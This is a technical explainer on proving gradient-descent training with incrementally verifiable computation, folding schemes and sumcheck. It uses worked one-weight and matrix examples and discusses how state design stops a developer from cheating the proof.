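# Incrementally verifiable computation and folding schemes for proving gradient-descent training

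## What a proof of a training run must show, and the tools it uses

A proof of training is cryptographic data that lets a developer show that a machine-learning model was produced by running a stated training procedure on a fixed set of data, while keeping both the model and the data secret. Training a neural network means repeating one computation, an update of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights), thousands of times or more. Incrementally verifiable computation (IVC) maintains one short proof for a repeated computation and updates it after every repetition, so the proof does not grow. Folding schemes, a later invention, greatly reduce the computation needed to produce the proof in IVC.

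Typically, a developer holds training data that it may not publish and weights that it does not want to give away. An outsider, perhaps a regulator or a paying customer, wants evidence of how the developer obtained those weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outsider often has only a model card or an online interface to go on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that a fine-tuning service can cheat by skipping part of a customer's data or using settings other than the agreed ones. The customer would see only the finished model. Rerunning the training would reveal whether the developer had cheated, but the outsider would need the developer's private information and about as much computing power as the developer.

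Instead, the developer can publish commitments, short values that fix the dataset and the weights without revealing them. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a proof of training as one in which the developer shows that it correctly trained the committed model on the committed dataset, and the outsider learns nothing else about either. For training by repeated updates, the developer must prove that the run started from the declared initial weights, that every batch of examples came from the committed dataset by the declared sampling rule, and that every update followed the declared arithmetic. It must also prove that each update began with exactly the weights the previous one produced, and that the last weights are the ones in the published commitment. Without the link between neighbouring updates, a developer could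 train honestly for the first half, swap in weights from another run, and train honestly for the second half.

Each training iteration (one update of the weights on one small batch of examples) adds three computations to the statement being proved: a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, a backward pass, which computes how each weight affected the error, and the update itself. Liang and colleagues consider proving all of this impractical for large language models with current techniques, so their system ignores the training history and proves only how the finished model scores on a test. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the operations they measured took 131 seconds to prove, regardless of how long training had lasted. But a model trained on stolen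 data can also score well on an auditor's test, so proving where the weights came from requires proving the updates.

### One formula, applied over and over

Take a model with a single weight *w*, which predicts *y* as *w·x*. For a training example (*x*, *y*) the error is *wx − y*. The usual measure of loss, half the squared error, has the gradient (*wx − y*)·*x*, meaning that this is how fast the loss rises as *w* rises. Gradient descent moves the weight the opposite way, by a fraction of the gradient that practitioners call the learning rate. With a learning rate of ½:

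new *w* = *w* − ½ (*wx − y*)·*x*

Starting from *w* = 0, three iterations on three examples go like this:

| Iteration | Weight before | Example (x, y) | Prediction | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 4) | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | (2, 6) | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |

The weight and the example change from row to row, but the formula stays the same. Training a real network follows the same pattern, with millions or billions of weights and a batch of examples in each iteration. Each row's output weight is the next row's input, so a proof must show that every row is computed correctly and that the weight passes unchanged from one row to the next.

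### Two methods that do not scale

A single training iteration can be proved with a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a short, one-message proof that a computation was done correctly. Checking the proof takes far less time than redoing the computation.

The developer could make one SNARK per iteration. *zkDL* (2023), an early system for proving training, proves a single iteration of a 200-million-parameter network in under a minute, with a proof of under 20 kilobytes. At that size, a run of 100,000 iterations produces up to 2 gigabytes of proofs. An outsider could download that much, but would then have to check all 100,000 proofs and also check that each iteration starts from the state the previous one produced. One way to allow the second check, used in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), is for each proof to refer to a short fingerprint of the state before the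 iteration and another of the state after it. The outsider compares the "after" fingerprint of each proof with the "before" fingerprint of the next. The download and the checking both grow in proportion to the length of the run, and every new outsider who wants to check must repeat all of it.

The developer could instead write the entire run as one circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications, and make a single SNARK for it. The proof would be short and quick to check, but making it would take a lot of memory, because the prover would have to handle the whole run's witness, the private values that make the statement true, at once. Xia and colleagues cite a system for proving low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a frozen model. With that system, proving one iteration on a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on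 an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles the layers one at a time. Counted the same way, a thousand iterations would allocate roughly 2.9 petabytes.

According to *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* (2025), earlier work improved the constants, but the prover's memory in deployed systems of the common type still grows linearly with the length of the computation. The paper proposes a prover that avoids this linear growth, so the obstacle lies in existing systems and may not be permanent. A single circuit has other drawbacks for training. The developer must fix the number of iterations before building it, and has no proof to show until the run is over.

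### Numbers, commitments and equations

Proof systems calculate exactly in a finite field. For a prime *p*, the field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. With *p* = 101, 60 + 50 gives 9, and −4 is the same as 97 because 97 + 4 = 101, which has remainder 0. Division is also possible, but 7/2 gives 54 instead of the 3.5 that training needs, because 2 · 54 = 108, which has remainder 7.

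The weight 3.5 therefore needs an encoding, usually as a fixed-point number. With a public scale of 10, for example, 3.5 is stored as 35. Multiplying two such numbers also multiplies their scales, so the prover has to scale the product back down and show that it rounded properly. Products can also overflow. In this small field, 3.5 × 0.4 becomes 35 · 4 = 140, which wraps around to 39, so the correct answer of 1.4 is lost. Real fields are much larger. Xia and colleagues give about 256 bits per number for proof systems based on elliptic curves and 31 to 64 bits for recent small-field systems.

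To commit to the weight 3.5, the developer can hash it together with a long random number. A hash function turns any input into a short, random-looking string. The developer publishes this string and can later open the commitment by revealing the weight and the random number. Finding a different pair with the same hash is infeasible, so the developer cannot change the weight afterwards. Cryptographers call this property binding. The random number makes the commitment hiding, which means outsiders cannot work out the weight from the string. Without it, an outsider could hash 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 and so on until one matched.

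In iteration 2 of the table, the public part of the statement might consist of commitments to the old weight, the new weight and the training example. The witness then contains the weights 2 and 4, the example (2, 6), the prediction 4, the gradient −4 and the random numbers inside the commitments. A proof system needs the computation as equations, and R1CS (rank-1 constraint system) is a common format that allows one multiplication in each. Write *u* for the prediction, *g* for the gradient and *w′* for the new weight:

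- *w* · *x* = *u*
- (*u* − *y*) · *x* = *g*
- (2*w* − *g*) · 1 = 2*w′*

With the numbers from iteration 2, the equations become 2 · 2 = 4, (4 − 6) · 2 = −4, and (4 + 4) · 1 = 2 · 4. Iteration 3 would need fixed-point encoding and a rounding rule, because a new weight of 54 would satisfy the last equation as it stands.

To write this compactly, put the constant 1 and all the values into one list, *z* = (1, *x*, *y*, *w*, *u*, *g*, *w′*). Three matrices *A*, *B* and *C* pick out the left factor, the right factor and the result of each equation. In the notation of Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a textbook on the subject, the system becomes

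(*Az*) ∘ (*Bz*) = *Cz*

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrices encode the update formula, so they are identical for all iterations, and only *z* differs. Folding schemes depend on this.

### What a SNARK guarantees

Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness can always produce a proof that the checker, or verifier, accepts. Soundness is harder to achieve. It means that if the statement is false, no prover with realistic computing power can get a proof accepted, except with negligible probability. The definition limits the prover's computing power because accepted "proofs" of false statements do exist, but finding one takes more computation than is feasible.

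Soundness guarantees only that a witness exists, which means very little for statements about commitments. Infinitely many inputs share each hash, so some weights and some random number will produce nearly any published string. The developer has to show that it *knows* such values. Cryptographers formalize this by requiring an extractor, a procedure that could recover the witness from any prover who succeeds often enough. The extractor is used in security arguments, and nobody runs it in practice. The K in SNARK stands for this knowledge property.

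Zero knowledge protects the developer because the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement. Not every SNARK has this property. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the blockchain world often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely short. This matters for a developer with private data, since a short proof without zero knowledge may leak information about the weights.

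### Checking a sum without adding it up

Suppose a batch has four examples, with gradients 1, 4, 3 and 6, and the prover claims that they add up to 14. Sumcheck is a protocol that lets the verifier test the claim without adding the four numbers. The first step is to turn the list into a polynomial. Here *g*(*X*₁, *X*₂) = 1 + 2*X*₁ + 3*X*₂ works because it takes the values 1, 4, 3 and 6 at the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

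The prover sums over *X*₂ only and sends the result, 5 + 4*X*₁. The verifier evaluates this at 0 and 1, gets 5 and 9, and checks that they add up to 14. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, where the prover's line has the value 45. The prover now has to justify 45 as the sum over the remaining variable, and sends *g*(10, *X*₂) = 21 + 3*X*₂. The values at 0 and 1 are 21 and 24, which add up to 45. The verifier picks 7, where this line has the value 42. The last step is to check this value against *g* itself, and *g*(10, 7) = 1 + 20 + 21 = 42.

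A prover that claims 15 must begin with a different line, because the values of 5 + 4*X*₁ at 0 and 1 add up to 14. It could send 5 + 5*X*₁, whose values add up to 15. Two different lines cross at most once, and these cross at 0, so unless the verifier picks 0, the prover must now justify another false claim. At *X*₁ = 10, for example, it must justify 55 when the true value is 45. In a field of 101 numbers, the verifier picks 0 with probability 1/101. The online textbook chapter *The Sum-Check Protocol* shows that, in general, a false claim has a negligible chance of surviving all the rounds if the polynomials have low degree and the field is of cryptographic size. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes only *n* rounds. Many proofs of training use sumcheck because each entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind, and matrix products make up most of the computation in a neural network.

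The verifier in the example had to evaluate *g*(10, 7), but it does not know *g* because the gradients are private. A polynomial commitment solves this problem. The prover commits to *g* before seeing any random number, and at the end proves that the committed polynomial has the value 42 at (10, 7), without disclosing the rest of it.

GKR, named after its inventors' initials, extends sumcheck from one sum to a circuit whose gates lie in layers. The protocol starts with a claim about the outputs and works backwards to the inputs. Each layer's values are sums over values in the layer before it, so one sumcheck turns a claim about a layer into a claim about the previous layer at a random point. In the one-weight model, the protocol would go from the new weight to the gradient, then to the prediction, and finally to *w*, *x* and *y*. In the basic form of GKR, the prover needs a polynomial commitment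 only for the inputs, not for the values in between.

In these protocols the verifier has to be present to supply random numbers. The Fiat-Shamir transform removes that need by having the prover compute each random challenge itself, as the hash of the statement and everything it has sent so far. The proof becomes a file that anyone can check at any time. But the transform also gives a dishonest prover more attempts at cheating. The prover who claims 15 has a 1-in-101 chance of fooling a live verifier, and only one attempt. When it computes the challenges itself, it can privately try one false line after another, and will find a challenge that lets it pass after about a hundred attempts. Thaler notes that 2⁶⁰ hash evaluations are feasible today, and gives 100 or 128 bits as the usual minimum for proofs of this type, meaning that a forgery should take at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

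### Joining the iterations

Valiant (2008) introduced IVC in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency*. The paper opens with a computation that takes many human generations. Each generation computes until it dies, then leaves the next one the current state and a proof that the state is correct, so that the heirs don't lose faith and abandon the project. Such a computation raises the same two problems as training. For *t* steps in memory of size *k*, a complete record of the states takes space *t·k*, and somebody has to read it. The short proofs known at the time needed memory of at least *t* to produce.

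Valiant proposed merging proofs. In the one-weight model, one proof shows that an iteration leads from 0 to 2, and another that an iteration leads from 2 to 4. Merging them should give a proof, no longer than either, that two iterations lead from 0 to 4. Valiant knew no direct way to do this, so the merged proof instead shows that its maker has seen convincing proofs of both claims. This requires the knowledge property, because convincing proofs of false statements exist but are infeasible to find. Proving only that a convincing proof exists would therefore not support a claim, but proving that somebody held one is good evidence for it. The available security arguments treated the hash function as an ideal source of randomness, which no circuit can contain, so Valiant had to make the strong assumption that the proofs stay secure when a concrete function replaces it.

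One way to join iterations, which stays close to this plan, is to check the previous proof inside the next one. Checking a proof is an ordinary computation (read it, test some equations, accept or reject), so the prover can write it as equations and add them to those of the iteration. The third proof then shows that the formula leads from 4 to 3.5, and also that the prover held a valid proof that two iterations lead from 0 to 4. An outsider checks only the third proof. The developer can delete the older ones and needs memory for only one iteration and one check at a time. The check, called the verifier circuit, adds work to each iteration, which Thaler calls the overhead of recursion. A single-circuit proof doesn't have this overhead. If the check is larger than the iteration, it takes up most of the prover's time. Kaizen, the system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues, joins iterations in this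 way.

The other way is to fold the previous statement into a running one and put off proving it. A folding scheme combines two statements of the same form into one that is true only if both were, except with negligible probability. Suppose a prover claims that two hidden numbers *a* and *b* are both zero. The verifier picks a random *r* and checks only whether *a* + *r·b* is zero. Unless both numbers are zero, at most one value of *r* in the whole field gives that result. In training, the developer folds each iteration's equations into a running instance, a single statement that stands for all the iterations so far, and makes a short proof of it at the end. The verifier circuit then only has to check the folding, which is much less work than checking a proof. R1CS equations contain multiplications, so they do not combine as simply as *a* and *b* do, and *Nova*, by Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla,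 loosens the format slightly so that it can be folded.

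## Writing training as one repeated step

Checking the previous proof and folding the previous statement both require a computation that repeatedly applies one fixed function to its own output. The developer therefore has to write training as such a function and decide what it takes as input and what it passes to the next step. If the function leaves room for cheating, the developer can cheat and still produce a valid proof, even if the proof system is flawless.

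### The formal definition

Kothapalli and colleagues define IVC for a step function *F* with two inputs:

*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*(*z*ᵢ, *ω*ᵢ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the state after *i* steps, and *ω*ᵢ (omega) is extra input that the prover supplies for the next step without showing it to the verifier. An IVC scheme has four algorithms:

- *G* generates public parameters for a chosen security level *λ*.
- *K* turns the parameters and *F* into a proving key and a verification key.
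- *P* produces the proof Πᵢ from the proving key, the step number *i*, the states *z*₀, *z*ᵢ₋₁ and *z*ᵢ, the private input *ω*ᵢ₋₁ and the previous proof Πᵢ₋₁.
- *V* takes the verification key, *i*, *z*₀, *z*ᵢ and Πᵢ, and accepts or rejects.

Completeness means that if *V* accepts Πᵢ₋₁ and the prover applies *F* correctly once more, *V* accepts Πᵢ with probability 1. Succinctness means that the proof does not grow with the number of steps.

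Knowledge soundness concerns a prover who claims that *n* steps lead from *z*₀ to some state *z*. For every constant *n* and every efficient prover, there must be an efficient extractor that recovers private inputs *ω*₀, …, *ω*ₙ₋₁ from that prover. Apply *F* to *z*₀ with these inputs, *n* times in all, and call the result *z*ₙ. The definition then requires

Pr[*V* accepts (*n*, *z*₀, *z*, Π) and *z*ₙ ≠ *z*] ≤ negl(*λ*)

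where negl(*λ*) is a negligible probability. In training, the extractor would recover every batch and every gradient, so a developer whose proof passes must have had a complete run from *z*₀ to *z*.

The definition lets the prover pick *F*, so an outsider has to confirm that the verification key belongs to the agreed training procedure. *K* is deterministic, so anyone who has *F* can run *K* and compare the keys. The outsider must also inspect *z*₀. If the initial weights come from a stolen model, the proof is still valid, but it covers only the training done afterwards.

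This definition does not require zero knowledge. Nova's intermediate proofs do not hide the private inputs, so Kothapalli and colleagues have the prover finish with a zero-knowledge SNARK. *V* reads *z*₀ and *z*ᵢ directly, so a developer with secret weights can store commitments to them in the state instead of the weights themselves.

### What the state has to hold

The simplest choice for *F* is one training iteration. Every step also includes the verifier circuit, which takes about 20,000 equations in Nova. If a step were only the three-equation update of the one-weight model, the verifier circuit would make up nearly all of it. *Folding Schemes*, an online tutorial, lists tiny steps as a common reason that systems using folding run slowly. An iteration of a real network is far larger than the verifier circuit, and a developer may split it into smaller steps to save memory.

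For a run with the widely used Adam optimizer, the state could be

*z*ᵢ = (weight commitment, optimizer commitment, dataset commitment, iteration counter, seed, settings)

In each step, *F* checks that the old weights match the commitment in *z*ᵢ, computes the update, and puts a commitment to the new weights in *z*ᵢ₊₁. Without these commitments, a prover could start each step from any weights.

**Optimizer values.** Plain gradient descent needs only the weights and the current gradient. Adam also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

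new *m* = *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

new *v* = *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

new *w* = *w* − *η* · *m̂* / (√*v̂* + *ε*)

The learning rate is *η*, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. In iteration *t*, Adam divides *m* by 1 − *β*₁ᵗ and *v* by 1 − *β*₂ᵗ. AdamW, the variant in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, also shrinks each weight slightly in every iteration. Since *m* and *v* each have one entry per weight, the prover must carry three times as many numbers from one iteration to the next as in plain gradient descent.

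If *F* accepted *m* and *v* as private inputs without comparing them with a commitment, a developer could control the update by entering false values. In the first iteration of the one-weight model, the gradient is −4. With *β*₁ = 0.9, *β*₂ = 0.999 and *η* = ½, honest averages that start at zero move the weight from 0 to about 0.5. A developer who enters −88.4 as the old *m* moves it to about 100 instead, even though all the arithmetic is correct. Resetting the averages to zero halfway through a run is less drastic, but it erases the influence of earlier gradients on later updates. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe an audit system that records a fingerprint of each update and reruns a random sample of the updates. They identify only three ways to get an invalid update into the record: replacing the optimizer values, the fingerprint of the weights, or both.

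The developer can commit to the dataset with a Merkle tree, a common way to commit to many items at once. The developer hashes every example, hashes these hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that an example belongs to the tree, the developer supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues) uses this method to prove differentially private training, which limits the size of gradients and adds random noise to them so that the model reveals little about any one person. Its state contains the root, and every step must pass it on unchanged. If the root were a private input, the developer could use a different dataset in each iteration and still supply valid membership proofs.

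The state includes a counter because *F* needs the iteration number to choose the batch, set the learning rate and apply Adam's correction. *V* receives the number of steps, so nobody can pass off a run of 1,000 steps as one of 100,000, but *F* receives only the state and the private input. If the developer could enter the iteration number freely as private input, it could call every iteration number 1 and train on the same batch each time, or jump from 500 to 601 and leave out a hundred batches. Keeping the counter in the state prevents this because *F* adds one to it at each iteration.

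Training on the same examples in a different order produces a different model. The one-weight run used (1, 4), (2, 6) and (1, 3), in that order, and ended at 3.5. In reverse order, the weight goes from 0 to 1.5, then 4.5, then 4.25. A developer who can choose the order after the fact can try many orders and keep the model they like best, or repeat some examples and never use others. Every update would still be correct, and every example would still come from the committed dataset.

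The state therefore includes a seed, and *F* computes each batch from the seed and the counter. With a public seed, anyone can work out which positions in the dataset a batch came from, though not what the examples contain. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also has a private mode, in which the developer proves that the examples belong to the dataset without revealing their positions. Proving membership doesn't establish the order in which examples were used, so the proof must also show that the hidden positions follow the sampling rule. *OVIG* (2026), another design that reruns parts of the training, fixes the whole batch schedule in a public task description before training starts.

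If the developer picks the seed alone, it can try out many seeds instead of many orders. Cryptographers call this grinding. In VeriDP, the developer commits to a secret number *k* and computes each iteration's seed as

seed = *k* ⊕ hash(commitment to *k*, run identifier, iteration, batch number, dataset commitment)

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. This stops the developer from reusing one iteration's seed in another. But the developer can compute the hash too, so before publishing anything it can test as many values of *k* as it can afford to train with. Abdolmaleki and colleagues present the construction as a defence against grinding, yet they also recommend publishing the commitment before training and adding outside randomness, such as a block hash from a blockchain. The outside randomness is what closes the gap, provided it appears only after the developer has committed to *k*,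 the dataset and the initial weights.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* puts the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer's constants and the sampling rule in a document whose hash is public, and the circuit checks its constants against that hash. Otherwise, a developer could set the learning rate to zero for an unwanted batch, which would advance the counter and count the batch as used without changing the weights.

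### What stays private

The private input *ω*ᵢ contains the batch, its membership proof, the old weights and optimizer values, the activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass), the gradients, and the random numbers used in the commitments. The next iteration doesn't use this batch's activations or gradients, so they aren't included in the state.

*F* must still check each of these values against something the developer cannot change. Otherwise the developer could invent examples or enter any gradient that leads to the weights it wants. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, found and fixed such a gap in a verifier for linear regression. The verifier did not check that the prediction errors agreed with the labels in the data, so a prover could in effect have trained towards labels it chose itself.

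Membership proofs require fairly few equations. Arun and Setty estimate in *Nebula* that Poseidon, a hash function designed for proof systems, takes about 250 equations per hash. In a dataset of a million examples, each path has 20 levels, so a batch of 16 needs 320 hashes, or about 80,000 equations, plus those for hashing the examples themselves.

Sharma selects the batch without a tree, using a list that has a 1 for each example in the batch and a 0 for every other example in the dataset. For four examples with gradients 1, 4, 3 and 6, the list (0, 1, 0, 1) selects the second and fourth, and multiplying each gradient by its entry and adding the results gives 10. Sumcheck can prove such a sum, but it runs over the whole dataset in every iteration, even when the batch is small, so the tree is the better choice for large datasets. In Sharma's experiments, on a table of credit-card customers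 with up to 23 features, prover time grew in proportion to the size of the dataset and reached about 3 seconds per iteration.

Sharma's protocol also leaves a dataset swap possible. A bank wants to know whether a company trained on the bank's customer records. The company commits to its training data twice, column by column for the training proof and record by record for the comparison with the bank's data. The protocol assumes but does not prove that the two commitments contain the same data, so a dishonest company could train on one dataset and present another for the comparison. Sharma calls a proof linking the two commitments the highest priority for future work.

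### Carrying the weights from step to step

A batch is small, but the set of weights is large, and gradient descent normally changes every weight in each iteration. The way the state represents the weights can therefore determine most of the computation needed for proving.

The most direct method is to hash all the weights inside the circuit. *F* hashes the old weights and compares the result with the state, then hashes the new weights for the next state. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* tests Kaizen on a network with 10 million weights. If each hash takes in one weight and needs 250 equations, hashing the old weights takes 2.5 billion equations, and hashing the new ones takes another 2.5 billion. Kothapalli and colleagues measured about one microsecond per equation for Nova on a 16-core machine, with steps of about a million equations. At that rate, the 5 billion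 equations would take 83 minutes per iteration. Kaizen proves a whole iteration for a network of this size in 22 minutes, though on a different machine.

Packing several weights into one field element reduces the number of hashes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* recommends up to 16 bits before the binary point and 16 after it, so seven weights fit into one element of a 256-bit field. The 10 million weights then need about 1.43 million hashes, and the two rounds of hashing take 714 million equations, or 12 minutes at the same rate. Hashing Adam's averages too triples the number of equations, to 15 billion without packing and 2.1 billion with it. The hashing also fills the witness with large random-looking numbers, which take longer to commit to than small ones. In tests reported in *Folding Schemes*, Nova's code took 35 milliseconds to commit to about a million 16-bit numbers, and 99 milliseconds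 for 64-bit numbers.

A Merkle tree over the weights lets *F* change one weight without hashing the others. For 10 million weights, the tree has 24 levels. *F* must check the old path and compute the new one, so each change takes 48 hashes, or 12,000 equations. Changing every weight this way takes 120 billion equations. Rebuilding the whole tree takes far fewer, but about as many as hashing every weight directly. The tree therefore saves equations only when an iteration changes less than about one weight in 24.

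A polynomial commitment avoids the hashing. It treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, so the list (2, 4) becomes 2 + 4*X*, which equals 42 at *X* = 10. Changing the list to (2, 5) changes that value to 52. Two different lists of 10 million weights can give the same value at fewer than 10 million points. That is a tiny share of a 256-bit field, so one random point is enough to tell the lists apart, as in sumcheck.

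Neighbouring steps can share a commitment to the weights. The proof for one step uses it to commit to the updated weights, and the proof for the next step uses it to commit to the starting weights. Because the commitment is binding, both steps must use the same weights. The state contains only this short commitment.

| Method | Equations per iteration to link 10 million weights |
|---|---|
| Hash every weight | 5 billion |
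| Hash with seven weights packed together | 714 million |
| Merkle tree, one path per changed weight | 120 billion |
| Shared polynomial commitment | No hashing of weights, but checks of the claimed values |

These checks require a lot of computation if the verifier circuit has to carry them out in full. Kaizen uses polynomial commitments that the prover can aggregate, which reduces the work inside the recursion. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025), which proves the training of recurrent networks, combines the commitments and proofs of the individual steps in Merkle trees to produce one final commitment and one short proof.

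For folding schemes, Arun and Setty propose commitment-carrying IVC, in which the proof comes with a running commitment to the private inputs of all the steps. A folding prover commits to its witness anyway, so this adds only a few hashes per step. The prover can then derive a random point from the commitment and compare stored values using a few multiplications and a range check for each. The drawback is that the prover must commit to everything it will compare before it can derive the point. To keep the proof extendable, Arun and Setty prove the computation in stretches and fold the stretches together, checking that each one starts with the memory contents from the end of the previous one. In training, the memory would hold the weights and the optimizer values.

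The developer can also reduce the data it has to carry. With ten iterations per step, *F* links the weights only at the beginning and end of each group. This cuts the linking work per iteration to a tenth but makes the circuit about ten times larger. Fine-tuning only a small add-on helps more, and Xia and colleagues call it the natural starting point for proofs of training. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an add-on of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, so the trainable weights and Adam's averages shrink by a factor of 256.

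### Iterations that differ

Basic IVC uses the same *F* in every step, but the steps of a real training run can vary. A learning-rate schedule is easy to handle because *F* can compute the rate from the counter and the published settings. A changing batch size is harder because a circuit has a fixed number of places for examples. The developer can build the circuit for the largest batch and have *F* ignore empty places, though proving a small batch then takes as much computation as proving a large one. The schedule must determine which places are empty, or the developer could leave out examples at will.

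Evaluation passes measure the model on test examples without changing the weights, so the developer can leave them out of the training proof and prove a score separately for the committed weights. But if the score affects training, for instance when the developer lowers the learning rate after progress stalls, *F* must include the evaluation, and the state must include the results used to make that decision.

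The alternative to one large circuit is a set of step functions *F*₁, …, *F*ₗ, one for each type of step. Arun and Setty describe this as non-uniform IVC. A function *φ* chooses which one to apply, based on the current state and the private input:

*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*_φ(*z*ᵢ, *ω*ᵢ)(*z*ᵢ, *ω*ᵢ)

In suitable schemes, the prover's work in each step depends only on the function it uses. A single circuit containing all the functions can require as much work in every step as all of them combined. Arun and Setty estimate about 10,000 gates for each folding, which is a lot for a single processor instruction but very little compared with a training iteration. For training, *φ* should depend only on the state. If it also depended on private input, the developer could choose an evaluation pass whenever it wanted to avoid an update.

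### Stopping at any iteration

With IVC, the developer does not have to choose the length of the run in advance. After every iteration, Kaizen produces a commitment to the current model and a proof that covers all the training so far. To stop, the developer publishes the latest state, the number of steps and the proof. To continue later, the developer needs the current weights and optimizer values, the state, and whatever the scheme keeps from the previous step, but no older batches or gradients.

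Some learning-rate schedules depend on the planned length, for example by falling to zero in the last iteration. The settings must then include that length, even though the developer can still stop early and prove the shorter run. The developer can also watch the test scores and publish the model from the iteration where they happen to be highest, and the proof would still be valid. If the outsider expects a particular length, it can compare that with the step number *V* receives. If the agreed procedure is to stop once the score no longer improves, *F* must also check that condition.

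## Proving one gradient update with sumcheck

Sumcheck lets a developer prove the matrix products in a training iteration with far less extra arithmetic than computing them takes. Rounding and activation functions account for little of the arithmetic in training, but they are not simple sums and products, and they take up most of the proving time in large language models.

### Checking a matrix product at one point

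Suppose a layer multiplies the weights *W* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by the inputs *X* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each column of *X* is one training example. The product is *Z* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

One bit for the row and one for the column are enough to point to any entry of *W*, so *W*(0,0) = 1, *W*(0,1) = 2, *W*(1,0) = 3 and *W*(1,1) = 4. The multilinear extension of *W* is the only polynomial that takes these four values and has degree at most one in each variable:

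*W*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)·1 + (1 − *x*)*y*·2 + *x*(1 − *y*)·3 + *xy*·4 = 1 + 2*x* + *y*

The polynomial is also defined at points where the matrix has no entries, such as *W*(2,4) = 9. The polynomial for *X* is 5 + 2*x* + *y*, and the one for *Z* is 19 + 24*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs 12 variables for the row and 12 for the column.

The three extensions satisfy

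*Z*(*r*₁, *r*₂) = Σ *W*(*r*₁, *b*) · *X*(*b*, *r*₂)

where the sum runs over *b* = 0 and *b* = 1, or over all 12-bit strings for the larger matrix. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are bits, this is the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices. Both sides have degree at most one in each variable of *r*₁ and *r*₂, and only one such polynomial fits the values at the bits, so the two sides are equal everywhere.

The verifier picks *r*₁ = 2 and *r*₂ = 3, where *Z*(2, 3) = 100. Since *W*(2, *b*) = 5 + *b* and *X*(*b*, 3) = 8 + 2*b*, the prover sends the round polynomial (5 + *b*)(8 + 2*b*). Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60, which add up to 100. The verifier then sends the challenge 4, and the prover replies that *W*(2, 4) = 9 and *X*(4, 3) = 16. Their product, 144, matches the round polynomial's value at 4. This reduces the claim about the matrix product to one claim about *W* and one about *X*, both of which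 can be checked with polynomial commitments.

A prover who changes the first entry of *Z* from 19 to 20 changes the value at (2,3) from 100 to 102. The prover then needs a round polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 102, such as 40 + 20*b* + 2*b*². At the challenge 4 this polynomial equals 152, so the prover has to give two values with that product, say 8 and 19. The committed matrices give 9 and 16, so the check fails. The prover avoids detection only if the challenge is one of the at most two points where the false polynomial agrees with the true one.

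The random point must be chosen after the prover has fixed the matrices. If the prover knew in advance that the point would be (2,3), it could add 3 to the first entry of *Z* and 2 to the second, and the value at that point would still be 100.

Thaler introduced this protocol in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013). For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications, which the prover has to do anyway to train the model. For the proof, the prover combines the rows of *W* into one list and the columns of *X* into another, as with (5, 6) and (8, 10) in the example. That takes 34 million multiplications, and the 12 rounds of sumcheck then work on lists of only 4,096 numbers. By the formulas in *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2023),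 the prover sends 38 field elements, or 1.2 kilobytes at 256 bits each. The verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 24 divided by the size of the field.

The prover also never commits to the 69 billion partial products. A direct R1CS encoding would need an equation and a witness entry for each one. At the speed of Nova's code for 16-bit numbers, committing to them would take about 40 minutes, while committing to the 34 million entries of *W* and *X* takes just over a second.

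### The three products of a layer

Training a fully connected layer takes three matrix products. The forward pass computes *Z* = *WX*. The backward pass receives *E*, the gradient of the loss with respect to *Z*, and computes two more:

- the weight gradient *G* = *EX*ᵀ, which the update needs
- the input gradient *D* = *W*ᵀ*E*, which goes to the layer before

The superscript ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. In the extension, this only swaps the two arguments, so the prover needs no new commitment for *X*ᵀ or *W*ᵀ:

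*G*(*r*₁, *r*₂) = Σ *E*(*r*₁, *b*) · *X*(*r*₂, *b*)

*D*(*r*₁, *r*₂) = Σ *W*(*b*, *r*₁) · *E*(*b*, *r*₂)

The first sum runs over the examples in the batch and the second over the layer's outputs. With a batch of 16, the sumcheck for *G* takes only four rounds, however large the weight matrix is. The first layer doesn't need *D*, because its inputs are data, which training doesn't change. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses sumcheck this way for both the forward and backward passes to prove the fine-tuning of language models through small add-ons.

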